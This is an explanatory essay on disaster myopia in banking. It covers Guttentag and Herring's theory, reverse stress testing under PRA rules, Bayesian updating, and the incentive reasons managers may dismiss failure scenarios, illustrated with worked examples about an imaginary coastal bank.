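# Disaster myopia and why firms dismiss their own failure scenarios

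## Rare shocks, stress tests and a firm's own account of how it could fail

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of very rare, very damaging events. The economists Guttentag and Herring (1986) offered it in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* as one reason international banks tend to run too great a risk of insolvency.

Disaster myopia has become easier to examine since regulators began requiring British banks to write down the events that would put them out of business. Each bank's managers then decide whether those events are likely enough to act on. If they consider them far-fetched, the bank keeps the document on file and carries on as before.

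Firms that dismiss a failure scenario may well be right. Most disasters that a careful team can imagine will not happen in the next ten years, so quiet years tend to follow careless dismissals as well as sound ones. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which kind a given dismissal was. Companies that train the most capable AI models face a similar task when they publish their own assessments of the severe harm those models could do, which is partly why the longer experience of banks is useful.

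### Testing forwards and testing backwards

Guttentag and Herring define a shock as a very rare event with very large potential effects. Their examples for a bank are a default by a whole category of borrowers and a run by depositors. A firm's net worth is what it owns minus what it owes, and the firm is insolvent when its net worth is negative. Insolvency exposure is the degree to which a shock could wipe out a solvent firm's net worth.

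An imaginary bank on a holiday coast has lent £500 million to home buyers and £300 million to hotels, and it keeps £200 million in cash and government bonds. It owes its depositors £920 million, so its net worth is £80 million. Any loss larger than that would make it insolvent.

A stress test estimates a firm's losses in a chosen adverse scenario. Suppose the bank's risk team chooses a bad recession in which one in ten hotel loans and one in fifty home loans default, and the bank recovers half of what each defaulting borrower owes. The bank loses £15 million on the hotel loans and £5 million on the home loans. Its net worth falls from £80 million to £60 million, so it survives and the team reports a pass.

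A reverse stress test starts with a bad outcome and works back to a scenario that would produce it. In the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the ECB set the loss of capital and each bank supplied the scenario. The team on the coast now starts from a loss of £80 million. If home loans still lose £5 million, hotel loans must lose the other £75 million. Since half of each defaulted loan is recovered, hotels would have to default on £150 million, which is half of all the hotel lending. The recession in the first test caused far fewer hotel defaults. The team looks for something that could hit half the hotels at once and finds that a single tour operator fills most of their rooms. The first test could not have revealed this because nobody had included the tour operator in the recession scenario.

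A bank can also fail before its net worth is gone. In Britain, the rules on these tests are set by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. In guidance that takes effect in January 2027, the PRA (2026) treats a firm as having failed once the market loses confidence in it and it can no longer carry on its business. This might happen when most of its counterparties stop dealing with it, or when its shareholders refuse to put in new capital, and the PRA warns that it may happen well before the money runs out. Suppose the depositors on the coast would panic at a loss of £40 million. Losses of only £35 million on the hotels would then be enough to finish the bank, a much milder event than the first calculation suggested. Losses of that size would take defaults on £70 million of loans, less than half of the lending that depends on the tour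 operator.

The reverse test gives the bank a failure scenario in which the operator collapses, hotels empty, loans go unpaid and depositors leave. The scenario has a cause and a size, but the arithmetic so far doesn't give it a probability.

### Risk and uncertainty

How far anyone could supply that probability depends on where the case falls between risk and uncertainty, a distinction Guttentag and Herring take from John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. Under pure risk, an event's probability lies between zero and one, and we know it with complete confidence. Under pure uncertainty, we know nothing about its size. (Finance textbooks often use "risk" to mean the spread of possible outcomes around the expected one.) Most real cases lie between the two. We have some evidence and can make an estimate, and the more confidence the estimate deserves, the closer we are to risk.

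Rarity alone does not determine where an event falls between risk and uncertainty. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods once every twenty-five years on average. A flood is improbable in any given year, but if the terrain and climate stay the same, people can consult a record going back several centuries. Three hundred years of records would include about a dozen floods, all from the same underlying process. That is enough to estimate the probability of a flood well, so the flood falls near the risk end even though it is rare.

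Economic shocks are near the other extreme. How well we can estimate an event's probability from past occurrences depends on how often it occurs compared with how often its causes change. If the causal structure changes every time the event occurs, each occurrence belongs to a different process and the record gives no evidence about probabilities. Economies change too quickly for rare events to build up a usable record. We can also reach a confident estimate by understanding the mechanism, as when we know the chance of heads on a fair coin without having seen it tossed. Guttentag and Herring think our understanding of economic mechanisms is much too imprecise for that.

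Suppose the bank on the coast can see that the tour operator has traded for thirty years without failing. If the operator's true chance of failure were one in a thousand each year, it would survive thirty years about 97 per cent of the time. If the chance were one in fifty, twenty times greater, it would still survive that long about 55 per cent of the time. The thirty-year record is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Even this comparison assumes that the chance of failure stayed constant, which works for the flood plain but probably fails here because the holiday trade changed over those years.

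The bank could study the operator's accounts, find out when its debts fall due and read its contracts with the hotels. Spending on information and analysis can turn some uncertainty into risk, which Guttentag and Herring call the main purpose of risk analysis in most financial institutions. This research would narrow the range, though hardly to a single number.

They also accept that when the probability of a shock is unknown, nobody can show, before or after the event, that a firm's exposure to it was excessive. This is awkward for their own thesis. If the operator fails next spring, its directors can say that the chance really was one in a thousand and that they were unlucky, and one failure would not be enough to prove them wrong.

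### When a firm has to act

This matters more because the PRA does not require a bank to protect itself against every failure scenario it finds. No bank could, since every bank fails in some scenario. Under the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a firm must first identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. It must then take effective measures to prevent or mitigate the risk of failure, but only where the tests reveal a risk that is "unacceptably high when considered against the firm's risk appetite or tolerance". Risk appetite is the amount of risk that the firm itself has decided to accept. The earlier handbook rule, the PRA's *Reverse stress testing requirements*, stated this condition in the same words.

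The rule requires the firm to take measures when its estimate of the scenario's yearly probability is greater than the highest probability of failure it will tolerate, and the firm supplies both numbers.

Suppose the directors on the coast will tolerate a chance of failure of one in two hundred a year. If they put the tour operator's collapse at one in a thousand, they comply with the rule once they have recorded and approved the test, and they can go on lending to hotels. If they put it at one in fifty, they have to do something. The PRA then expects realistic measures that allow for how much time the firm would have to react, and expects the firm to consider changing its business plan. For this bank, that could mean lending less to hotels, or lending to hotels that do not depend on the operator. The scenario and the loss are the same in both cases, and thirty quiet years are compatible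 with either figure. Whether anything changes depends on the plausibility judgement, the decision whether a failure scenario is likely enough to call for action.

Ordinary stress tests involve a plausibility judgement too, but earlier. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, notes in its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) that a stress test is commonly described as evaluating a bank's finances under a "severe but plausible" scenario. Somebody has to decide what is plausible before the calculation starts, and a scenario rejected then may leave no record. In a reverse test, the firm judges plausibility after it has written down the chain of events and the damage, and the rule requires it to document the design and results. This makes it easier for an outsider to find and question a dismissal.

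The firm's own senior management or governing body must approve the test at least once a year. Since January, an amendment by the PRA (2026) has allowed small domestic deposit takers to do so every two years instead.

The managers' judgement is not final. The PRA may ask to see the test's design and results when it reviews a firm, and it undertakes to require action, if necessary, to prevent or mitigate a risk of failure that the test has revealed. This is a real check on a bank that dismisses an obvious danger. But the supervisor does not know the probability either, and it knows less about the business than the managers do, so it will find it hard to overrule a figure that nobody can show to be wrong. The outcome is therefore likely to depend largely on what the managers thought and why.

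### Two explanations for a dismissal

Suppose the directors on the coast settle on a probability of one in a thousand and approve the test. They may be correct, but if they aren't, there are two quite different explanations of how they may have reached that estimate.

On one account, the directors believe what they sign because they do not see the danger. The operator has never failed, none of them can recall a collapse like it, and the chance seems too small to be worth much of their time. This is disaster myopia, which Guttentag and Herring trace to two mental shortcuts: judging probability by how easily examples come to mind, and treating very small probabilities as zero.

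On the other account, the directors see the danger well enough but gain by dismissing it. Hotel lending brings in profit this year, and their bonuses may depend on it. If the operator collapsed, the losses would come in a later year, after several of the directors had left, and would fall mostly on shareholders, depositors or the government. The directors therefore have a reason to record the chance of a collapse as one in a thousand. Economists call it an agency problem when the person who makes a decision does not bear its full consequences.

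The minutes of the meeting could be identical in both cases. The Basel Committee, looking back at the financial crisis of the late 2000s, reported that boards and senior managers had often considered extreme or innovative scenarios implausible. That observation alone fits both accounts equally well.

Guttentag and Herring are known for arguing that managers underestimate the probability of shocks, but they also discuss managers who take excessive risks knowingly. They write that even managers who perceive the probabilities without bias may subject their firms to excessive exposure, either because their own pay rewards it or because they expect a government rescue. This is a little inconsistent with their earlier definition of exposure as excessive when a firm's policies rest on underestimates of the probability of shocks. Taken literally, that definition excludes managers who estimate correctly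 and take the gamble anyway. Guttentag and Herring plainly mean to include them, and they call disaster myopia only one of the possible causes of excessive exposure.

The accounts call for different remedies, so it matters which is right. Guttentag and Herring say that information confronts disaster myopia with contrary evidence "that may correct it". If the directors on the coast have failed to see the danger, someone can show them the operator's debts or the history of similar collapses elsewhere, and there is a fair chance that they will revise their estimate. If they already know all this, another report will change nothing, and the remedy has to alter what they stand to gain or lose, or give the decision to someone who does not profit from the answer.

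The two accounts partly overlap. Guttentag and Herring observe that some conditions that encourage myopia, such as pay tied to short-term results and the hope of government help, also make firms less willing to invest in information. A director may therefore sincerely miss a risk because he had no reason to look for it. He may also engage in motivated reasoning, weighing the evidence to reach the conclusion that suits him and then believing it. His statements in the minutes are then honest even though he has an interest in the answer, and it is an open question how much more evidence would change his mind.

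Still, the accounts lead to different predictions, so they can be tested. If people fail to see rare dangers, they should make the mistake with their own money as well as with other people's, and a recent disaster should make them more careful for a while. If managers dismiss dangers that they do see, they should do so more often when someone else bears the loss, and the firm's internal papers should sometimes show that they understood the danger. The value of the reverse stress test also depends on which account is right. The exercise gives new information to directors who overlooked the tour operator and may partly correct their mistake, but directors who already knew about the operator learn nothing from it, even though they approve the result.

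## Guttentag and Herring's theory of disaster myopia

In a 1984 article, *Credit Rationing and Financial Disorder*, Guttentag and Herring proposed an explanation for why professional lenders keep overlooking a danger. They applied it to international banks in the 1986 essay. In their account, the mistake starts with how people judge rare events and lasts because a market can go for decades without a shock that would correct it.

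### How quiet years lower the estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the habit of judging likelihood by ease of recall the "availability heuristic". It often works because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but recall also depends on other things, including how long ago the last example was. A banker who spent last year chasing bad loans can easily picture more of them, but thirty years later most of the people who did that work have retired. Davis's summary of the 1984 model in *Instability in the euromarkets and the economic theory of financial crisis* (1989) gives the example of loans to developing countries, where defaults became harder to imagine as the 1930s grew more distant and the managers who remembered them left.

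Under the threshold heuristic, managers round very low probabilities down to zero, which saves their attention. Some rule like this is unavoidable, since a board that discussed every conceivable disaster would have no time for anything else. But a low probability can still matter if the loss is large. The bank on the holiday coast has a net worth of £80 million, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything is an expected loss of £800,000 a year. Directors who round the 1 per cent down to zero leave that cost out of the price of their loans.

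Simple arithmetic shows how the two habits could combine. Suppose a lender starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen one shock in 25 years. After n more years without a shock, she puts the yearly probability of one at 1/(25 + n).

| Quiet years | Her estimate of the yearly probability | Chance of so long a quiet spell if the true rate is 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 66% |
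| 25 | 2.0% | 36% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 75 | 1.0% | 5% |

Suppose also that she ignores any probability below 2 per cent. Her estimate drops below that level just after year 25, and from then on she lends as though no shock could happen. By year 40 the formula gives 1.5 per cent. If the true rate had been 4 per cent, there would still have been about a one in five chance of forty years without a shock. The lender would then have cut her estimate by more than half because of a fairly ordinary run of luck.

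### What a careful learner would conclude

The lender in this example makes no error until she applies the threshold, because her formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule multiplies the weight a person gives to each possible yearly rate p by the chance of seeing the evidence if that rate were true. The chance of n quiet years at rate p is (1 − p)^n. If the lender's starting weights are proportional to (1 − p)^23, her average estimate is 1/25 at the start and exactly 1/(25 + n) after n quiet years.

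Guttentag and Herring claim in a footnote that, when shocks are very far apart, the Bayesian approach leads to the same behaviour as the availability heuristic: the subjective probability declines as time passes and "at some point reaches zero". They are right that it declines, but it never reaches zero. The lender's estimate takes 975 years to fall to one in a thousand. The estimate stays above zero for any starting weights that give some weight to a shock rate between zero and certainty. Such a rate leaves some chance of any number of quiet years, so Bayes' rule can shrink its weight but cannot remove it.

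According to Davis, the lenders in the 1984 model start out knowing that a financial crisis has a small but finite probability, but they do not know the distribution. Bayes' rule would therefore always keep their estimate of that probability above zero. The claim in the footnote can hold only for a Bayesian who also uses the threshold heuristic, and in that case the heuristic causes the error.

Even the decline in the lender's estimate depends on an assumption. If she counts forty quiet years as forty pieces of evidence, she is assuming that the same process was at work throughout, and Guttentag and Herring think that economies change too quickly for this. If she agreed with them and counted only the most recent twenty-five years on top of her starting beliefs, her estimate would stop falling at 1/50, or 2 per cent, however long the calm lasted. Change can also reduce the weight of old disasters.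 Guttentag and Herring note that bankers in the 1970s found it easy to discount the defaults of the 1930s, partly because the International Monetary Fund had not existed then. A careful learner might reasonably have discounted those defaults to some extent too.

A Bayesian and a person who relies on availability differ more clearly in how they treat recent events. Suppose two countries have each had one shock in the past sixty years, the first country five years ago and the second fifty-five years ago. A Bayesian who thinks the rate is constant gives both the same probability, 2/85 or about 2.4 per cent. A person who judges by ease of recall will think the first country is more dangerous.

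They also differ after a disaster. If a shock follows forty quiet years, the Bayesian lender's estimate doubles from about 1.5 to 3 per cent, then takes another sixty-six quiet years to halve. So a rational lender also becomes more careful after a disaster. Caution that rises much further than this and then fades within a few years would point to the availability heuristic.

### From a low estimate to a thin cushion

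The 1984 model connects mistaken beliefs to lending through the borrower's capital, meaning the borrower's own money at stake. In Davis's summary, a borrower with plenty of capital can borrow at close to the rate on a riskless loan, while a borrower with less pays a mark-up for the chance of default. Below some minimum level of capital, lenders refuse to lend at any rate.

The lender refuses instead of charging more interest because, past a certain point, it would lose more from extra defaults than it gained in interest. A hotel owner with none of her own money in the business has good reason to gamble on an expensive new wing, since she keeps the profit if it succeeds and the lender takes the loss if it fails. A higher interest rate makes the gamble more attractive, because safe projects no longer earn enough to cover the interest. The minimum capital the lender requires therefore depends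 on how widely returns vary and on how likely it thinks a financial crisis is.

As quiet years pass and the perceived probability falls, the minimum falls too. Lenders accept borrowers with thinner capital, let individual loans grow and concentrate on whichever class of customer has been profitable. They also let their own capital shrink relative to their loans. Davis notes that this can happen without a deliberate decision, because in an expanding economy the value of assets grows faster than the profits a bank retains. By the directors' own estimate, the risk of insolvency has not increased.

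A shock reverses all this at once. Lenders raise their estimate of the danger and the minimum capital they require, just as losses are reducing borrowers' capital. Many borrowers who qualified the day before cannot get credit at any price, and some formerly excellent ones have to pay heavy premiums. Those who are refused cannot get a loan by offering more interest, for the same reason that the hotel owner couldn't. This is why, in the model, a long calm might end in a crisis instead of a gradual tightening of terms.

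In the model, ordinary recessions happen often enough that lenders who misjudge them lose money and leave the market, so the beliefs of those who remain tend towards the truth. But a lender can misjudge the risk of a shock that comes once in several decades and go an entire career without losing money on the mistake.

### How competition removes the prudent lender

A lender who gets the probability right may even be at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a borrower wants £100 million, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a shock that would cost the lender half the loan. The expected loss is £1 million a year, so a prudent lender has to charge a premium of about 1 percentage point. A rival who ignores the shock can leave out the premium, and has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of going twenty years without a loss.

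For those twenty years the rival offers the better price and wins the business, and its accounts show no sign of a mistake. The prudent lender's premium, at £1 million a year, would take fifty years to build up to the £50 million that the shock would cost. The lender therefore has to hold extra capital in the meantime, which is another expense the rival avoids.

Davis writes that rivals who undercut prudent lenders may do so out of ignorance or because they are willing to leave the risk uncovered for competitive advantage. A lender who sees the danger may then cut its own price to match, because it would otherwise lose customers. Narrow margins across a market are therefore poor evidence of what any one lender believes.

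Competition also reduces banks' capital. Suppose the bank on the coast, with assets of £1,000 million and net worth of £80 million, earns £10 million a year, a return of 12.5 per cent on the shareholders' money. New lenders who charge nothing for the risk of the shock enter the market and push its profit down to £8 million, a return of 10 per cent. The bank can restore the old return by paying £16 million out to shareholders and replacing it with deposits (leaving aside the interest on those deposits), which reduces its net worth to £64 million. In the earlier reverse stress test, hotels had to default on £150 million of loans to make the bank insolvent. Now £118 million is enough, although the hotels are no riskier than before.

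Guttentag and Herring argue that banks in this position justify the lower capital by pointing to other banks that do the same. Once the lower level becomes normal, lenders base their prices on it, entrants compete away the extra return, and the banks have to cut capital again to keep up. They note that between 1973 and 1980 an average of sixty-six institutions a year entered the international bank loan market for the first time. Supervisors could in principle make every bank charge for the shock, but Guttentag and Herring suggest that in optimistic periods supervisors are likely to share the banks' myopia.

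Betting against high prices is harder in commercial property than in many other markets. In an article from Knowledge at Wharton, Richard Herring points out that there is no organised market for selling property short (profiting from a fall in price), and that new building can take two to eight years to respond to demand. A sceptical bank can decline to lend, but this has little effect on prices if others are eager to lend instead.

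### Reasons not to find out

The bank on the coast could have paid for research on the tour operator, but Guttentag and Herring list several conditions that make such spending look unnecessary. One is a policy of revocable commitments, their term for positions that a firm takes believing it can leave them quickly if danger appears. International banks did this mainly by making short-term loans. Citibank wrote in its 1981 annual report that shorter maturities reduced country risk by letting it adjust its exposure as conditions changed. A banker who expects to see trouble coming and get out in time has little reason to estimate how likely it is over the next ten years.

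The lenders cannot all get out at once. Suppose five banks have each lent a hotel chain £20 million for three months at a time, and the chain can raise £20 million in cash at short notice. Any one bank can leave safely, but if all five ask for their money, the chain has £20 million to meet claims of £100 million, and loans that were due in three months have no real repayment date. Guttentag and Herring call this a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that what is true of each member of a group is true of the group. Each bank may believe that it is the best informed and will leave first, but at most one can be right. Even that bank may fail to get out, because its departure could alarm the others before it has its money.

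Banks also relied on being able to withdraw their money quickly when they lent to one another. Just before the run on the American bank Continental Illinois in May 1984, sixty-six banks had claims on it larger than their own capital, and another 113 had claims worth between half and all of their capital. The essay reports that even bank lenders, who might be expected to know how to judge a bank, tended to rely on a borrower's general reputation, which could change at short notice.

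Hopes of a government rescue also discourage research, since a bank gains less from studying a loss it expects others to bear. They encourage herding too, in which banks keep their exposures and capital close to those of their peers. A government can let one reckless bank fail, but it will hesitate to let the whole banking system fail. Each bank therefore has a sensible reason to copy the others, but when they all do so, a problem that would have hurt one bank hurts them all.

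Continental Illinois showed that expecting help can encourage careless lending without protecting a bank from a run. Nine days after the first rumours, the American authorities explicitly guaranteed all the bank's creditors, but the run continued. Bankers told Guttentag and Herring that they still refused to lend to it because the guarantee lacked explicit legal safeguards.

Pay tied to short-term results also discourages research. But pay and hopes of rescue can tempt even managers who see the danger clearly to take the risk, so we can't tell from these conditions whether a bank's managers were myopic.

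### Why warnings may not help

Once a bank has lent heavily, cognitive dissonance gives its managers a further reason to reject bad news. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when new information suggests that a past decision was unwise. They may resolve it by ignoring or disputing the information, or by changing some other belief so that the decision still looks sound. Guttentag and Herring think this explains why banks were so slow to react before the debt crisis of 1982. They expect evidence of a rising probability of disaster to have little effect by itself, and think only a major shock is likely to change the bankers' minds.

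This part of the theory is weaker than the rest, because the essay also contains a different explanation for the same behaviour. A bank that already has a large loan to a struggling borrower may want to lend more to protect it. Suppose a hotel group owes a bank £50 million and will default next week unless it gets another £5 million. If it defaults now, the bank loses half of what it is owed, or £25 million. If the bank lends the money, the group has an even chance of recovering and repaying in full. If the group fails anyway, the bank loses half of £55 million, or £27.5 million. The expected loss is £13.75 million with the new loan and £25 million without it, so even a manager with no pride at stake would lend. A burst of lending just before a crisis therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the lenders refused to believe the warnings.

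Guttentag and Herring add that cognitive dissonance would not prove that the original decision was myopic either, since well-founded decisions can also go wrong. But they expect managers with good sources of information and a habit of inquiry to change their views sooner when new facts challenge them. A researcher could test this by comparing how much research banks had done on their borrowers with how quickly they reduced their lending.

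### What anyone could test

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia, because nobody can show that a firm's exposure was excessive, even after a shock. They compare it to diseases that doctors recognized by their symptoms long before they could identify the cause. They count a firm's lack of information about its exposure to a shock as a symptom, because such a firm has probably given the shock little thought.

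However, this symptom can have more than one cause. A bank that cannot say how many of its hotels depend on one tour operator may never have considered the question, or its directors may have suspected the answer and preferred not to have it in writing.

Some of the essay's historical examples are ambiguous in the same way. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted on a huge loan and ruined the three most important banks in Europe. The Medici knew the danger of lending to rulers and strictly prohibited it in the agreements setting up their subsidiaries. They then made exceptions, lent heavily to Charles the Bold of Burgundy and Edward IV, and suffered defaults that contributed to the bank's decline. Guttentag and Herring include this in a history of infrequent shocks that they think encouraged myopia. But the Medici had the danger on record in their prohibitions, so they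 seem to have given in to temptation at least as much as they forgot the risk.

Hindsight makes it easy to conclude that any lender who lost money was blind to the risk. In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen reviewed what economists wrote during the American housing boom of the 2000s and found that the profession had offered little to contradict the optimistic forecasts, although many observers have argued that lenders ignored plain evidence of massive overvaluation. The forecasts may still have been bad, but a lender who consulted the experts might have come away reassured.

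To avoid the charge of hindsight, Guttentag and Herring also examined a danger that had not yet caused a crisis, which was that banks dependent on short-term borrowing might suddenly be unable to renew it. They argued that exposure to this danger had risen under conditions that favour myopia, but admitted that they could not show its probability to be uncomfortably high. Short-term funding markets did seize up in 2007 and 2008, which supports their argument, though perhaps not by much, because a warning with no date or probability has a good chance of coming true eventually.

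A more serious objection is that a rational lender will also look myopic after a long quiet spell. Suppose there are a hundred separate markets with a true shock rate of 4 per cent a year, each with a lender who initially estimates the annual probability at 1/25 and updates it by Bayes' rule. After forty years, about twenty of the markets will have had no shock, and their lenders will put the probability at 1.5 per cent. If a shock then hits one of these markets, an investigator will find that the lender had more than halved her estimate and reduced her reserves accordingly, and would naturally call this disaster myopia.

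Lenders in the other markets overestimate the risk often enough to balance these underestimates. Where there have been two shocks in forty years, for example, the estimate is 3/65, or about 4.6 per cent. The average estimate across all hundred markets should be 4 per cent, which is correct. Disaster myopia is by definition systematic, so it requires the average estimate to be too low. A study of only those markets where calm ended in disaster cannot establish this, because it leaves out the lenders who were too cautious.

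Researchers can test the theory if they can compare many forecasts with many outcomes, even though they cannot show that any single dismissal was wrong. If a hundred banks each put their yearly chance of failure at one in a thousand, about two should fail in twenty years. Twenty failures would suggest that the estimates were much too low. But researchers would have to allow for shocks that hit many banks at once, because twenty failures in one crisis are closer to one unlucky event than to twenty independent ones.

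Forecasts of ordinary losses are easier to test because such losses happen every year. Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts*, used confidential filings that American banks make to their supervisors and found that the banks' forecasts overreact to current conditions. This is good evidence that professional lenders with data and staff can make systematic errors, but only indirect evidence about rare shocks. Herring (1999), in *Credit Risk and Financial Instability*, observed that credit risk models perform well for frequent hazards but are poorly suited to rare and severe ones. A bank could correct all the errors in its yearly forecasts and still not know how likely a rare, severe shock was.

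### Later models of neglected risk

Economists have since built formal models of similar mistakes. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2010), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, assume that investors want completely safe securities and overlook certain unlikely outcomes. For example, an imaginary pool of mortgages pays £100 million in good times, £90 million in a downturn and £60 million in a housing crash. Investors who overlook the crash regard the first £90 million as safe, so a bank can sell them £30 million more in supposedly safe securities than if they had considered it. When they realise that a crash is possible, they all want to return to traditional safe assets such as government bonds, and the market for the new securities becomes fragile.

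In Guttentag and Herring's account, borrowing and thin capital turn the mistake into a crisis. Gennaioli and colleagues show that a market can become fragile without either, because banks have issued too many of the new securities. But they assume the neglect and work out its consequences, while Guttentag and Herring try to explain why it grows over time. Their model also doesn't settle whether the banks share the investors' mistake or act out of self-interest, since a bank that believes the securities are safe and a bank that knows better can both sell the extra £30 million.

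Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2017) goes further towards explaining when people neglect a risk. In its model, people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. Roughly, the probability they assign to each outcome is its new probability multiplied by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, scaled so that the results add up to one. If good news lowers the true chance of default from 4 to 2 per cent, people believe it is about 1 per cent. If bad news raises it from 2 to 4 per cent, they believe it is nearly 8. Lenders therefore charge too little after good news and too much after bad, and the price of credit later moves back predictably.

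The availability heuristic and overreaction to news lead to different predictions. Suppose borrowers' finances steadily worsen over ten years without a default. If lenders judge the risk of default by how easily they can recall one, their estimate should keep falling. If they overreact to news, as Bordalo and colleagues suppose, their estimate should rise by more than the facts justify.

Other economists explain risky lending without assuming any misperception. *Foreseen Risks* models a bank whose willingness to take risks depends on its franchise value, roughly the future profits its owners would lose if it failed. A bank with a valuable franchise has good reason to hold safe assets. Competition reduces that value, so the owners have less to lose and may knowingly choose riskier loans. An outsider would see the same thin margins and rising exposure that Guttentag and Herring attribute largely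 to myopic rivals. Evidence of what the bankers privately expected, or what they were doing with their own savings, would help distinguish the two explanations.

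## Why a manager can gain by calling a failure scenario implausible

The bank modelled in *Foreseen Risks* gambles knowingly because its owners have little to lose. A manager may do the same even when the owners could lose a lot, because she usually bears only a tiny part of the firm's losses.

Suppose a bank's trading business earns $80 million a year and has a 2 per cent chance each year of a shock that would cost $5 billion. The shock costs $100 million a year on average, so the bank expects to lose $20 million a year by keeping the business open. The manager who runs it knows all this. She receives a bonus of $1 million a year, and a shock would cost her $3 million in forfeited pay and lost earnings. Her expected loss is therefore $60,000 a year, which leaves her $940,000 ahead. If she moves to another job after four years, she has a 92 per cent chance (0.98⁴) of leaving before any shock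 happens.

Better information about the probability would hardly affect her choice. The bank should close the business if the yearly chance of a shock is above 1.6 per cent ($80 million divided by $5 billion), but the manager gains from keeping it open unless the chance is above 33 per cent ($1 million divided by $3 million). She would still want to keep it open if a researcher convinced her that the chance was 5 or even 10 per cent. This doesn't depend much on her being indifferent to risk. If she weighed the $3 million loss as though it were $30 million, its expected cost at a 2 per cent chance would be $600,000 a year, still less than her $1 million bonus.

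### Choosing the label

Managers are often asked whether a failure scenario is plausible, but they seldom have to say openly that they want to run a business that loses money on average. Suppose the $5 billion loss would sink the bank, and the bank will tolerate a 0.5 per cent chance of failure each year. If a manager honestly put the chance of that loss at 2 per cent, the bank would have to act.

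If the manager calls the scenario plausible, she has to cut positions or buy protection, new trades wait for approval, and committees and supervisors ask for papers. Suppose this halves her bonus to $500,000 and removes the danger. If she calls the scenario implausible, she keeps the full $1 million. The bank might try to discourage this by taking another $2 million from anyone who dismissed a scenario that then came true. A shock would then cost her $5 million, or $100,000 a year on average, and she would still expect to make $900,000. The total penalty would have to exceed $25 million before the honest answer paid better.

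She may well escape the penalty too, since she can plead bad luck, and managers at other banks may have made the same estimate. A manager who answers honestly has no such protection. If a hundred managers correctly judge that a 2 per cent annual risk calls for action, about ninety-two of them will go four years without seeing the shock. They will have given up profits every year for no visible benefit, and their colleagues may consider them alarmists.

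Worries about reputation can also make managers too cautious. Rasmusen (1992) describes a model by Holmstrom and Ricart in which a manager's pay follows his estimated ability. He vetoes too many projects because he fears they will reveal how little ability he has. But this fear should be strongest when failures are frequent and come soon. A manager whose projects fail half the time will be found out quickly, while one who ignores a 2 per cent danger probably won't be. The same manager could therefore be timid about ordinary projects and relaxed about rare catastrophes.

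### Short horizons

Guttentag and Herring point out that a manager's exposure differs most from the firm's when shocks are very rare and people change jobs often. A consultant told them that most large American banks in the 1980s based incentive pay on annual performance. Accounting made this worse, because banks set aside reserves mainly for losses that had already occurred, were about to occur or recurred regularly, and tax law discouraged reserves against improbable losses. A loan officer's results therefore included the income from a risky loan but none of the cost of a possible shock. In testimony to the US Senate, the law professor Bebchuk (2012) similarly complained that executives had been able to cash out large sums based on short-term results.

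If managers dismiss failure scenarios because their horizons are short, they should dismiss fewer when they have to wait longer for their pay, and more when they expect to leave soon. An owner who runs her own firm and would bear all of any loss would not have this reason to dismiss them.

Deferring bonuses has a limited effect because withholding them cannot reduce the manager's gain below zero. Suppose the bank holds all four of her bonuses until ten years after she starts, and cancels them if a shock happens in that time. She has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of collecting the $4 million, so it is worth about $3.3 million to her. That is still better than closing the business and earning no bonus. But she would now choose a safer business that paid her $900,000 a year, or $3.6 million over the four years, whereas without the deferral she would have chosen the risky one.

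### Limited liability and rescue

Shareholders can also gain from dismissing a danger, because limited liability means they can lose only what they have invested in the firm. Suppose the bank's shareholders have $1 billion at stake. A $5 billion shock would cost them $1 billion, and the other $4 billion would fall on depositors and other creditors, or on the government if it rescued them. The shareholders receive $80 million a year from the trading business at an expected cost of $20 million, so they gain $60 million a year on average. The creditors and the government lose an average of $80 million a year. The combined loss is still $20 million a year, but a board acting in its shareholders' interest would keep the business open.

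Depositors with government insurance have no reason to check how much risk a bank takes, and Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026), in *Bank Governance*, argue that uninsured creditors also check less when they expect a bailout. So creditors are less likely to demand higher interest or move their money when a bank takes more risk. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, a speech he gave as a senior Bank of England official, explained why a government cannot credibly announce in advance that it will let a bank fail if the failure would destabilise the whole financial system. In his view, the banks whose failure would do most harm therefore have the weakest reason to manage risk. He reported that one banker had told officials that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests.

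If these incentives, rather than short horizons, lead managers to dismiss dangers, then managers who own many shares should do so too, and making them hold the shares for longer should not solve the problem. Managers should also dismiss dangers more often as the owners' stake shrinks. If the bank's shareholders had only $100 million left to lose, the shock would cost them $2 million a year on average.

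### Why risk staff lose the argument

A risk officer who persuaded the bank to close the trading business would save it $20 million a year on average. But in forty-nine years out of fifty, the accounts would show only that profits were $80 million lower. Guttentag and Herring observe that loan officers visibly add to each year's profit, while the contribution of staff who limit exposure is harder to see, so loan officers gain influence over policy during a profitable expansion. Haldane compares decisions in a bank to an arm-wrestle between risk-takers and risk managers, which becomes one-sided when returns are high and risks seem low.

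Dismissals can become more common in this way even if pay and everyone's estimates of the danger stay the same. The risk officer might write the same warning in the thirtieth quiet year as in the first, but by then the people who run the business can more easily ignore him. The availability heuristic also predicts more dismissals as the calm goes on, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which explanation is right. We might be able to tell from the bank's internal papers. The risk staff's own estimates should fall along with the rest if everyone is becoming myopic, but if the risk staff are losing influence, their estimates should stay high while other people overrule them.

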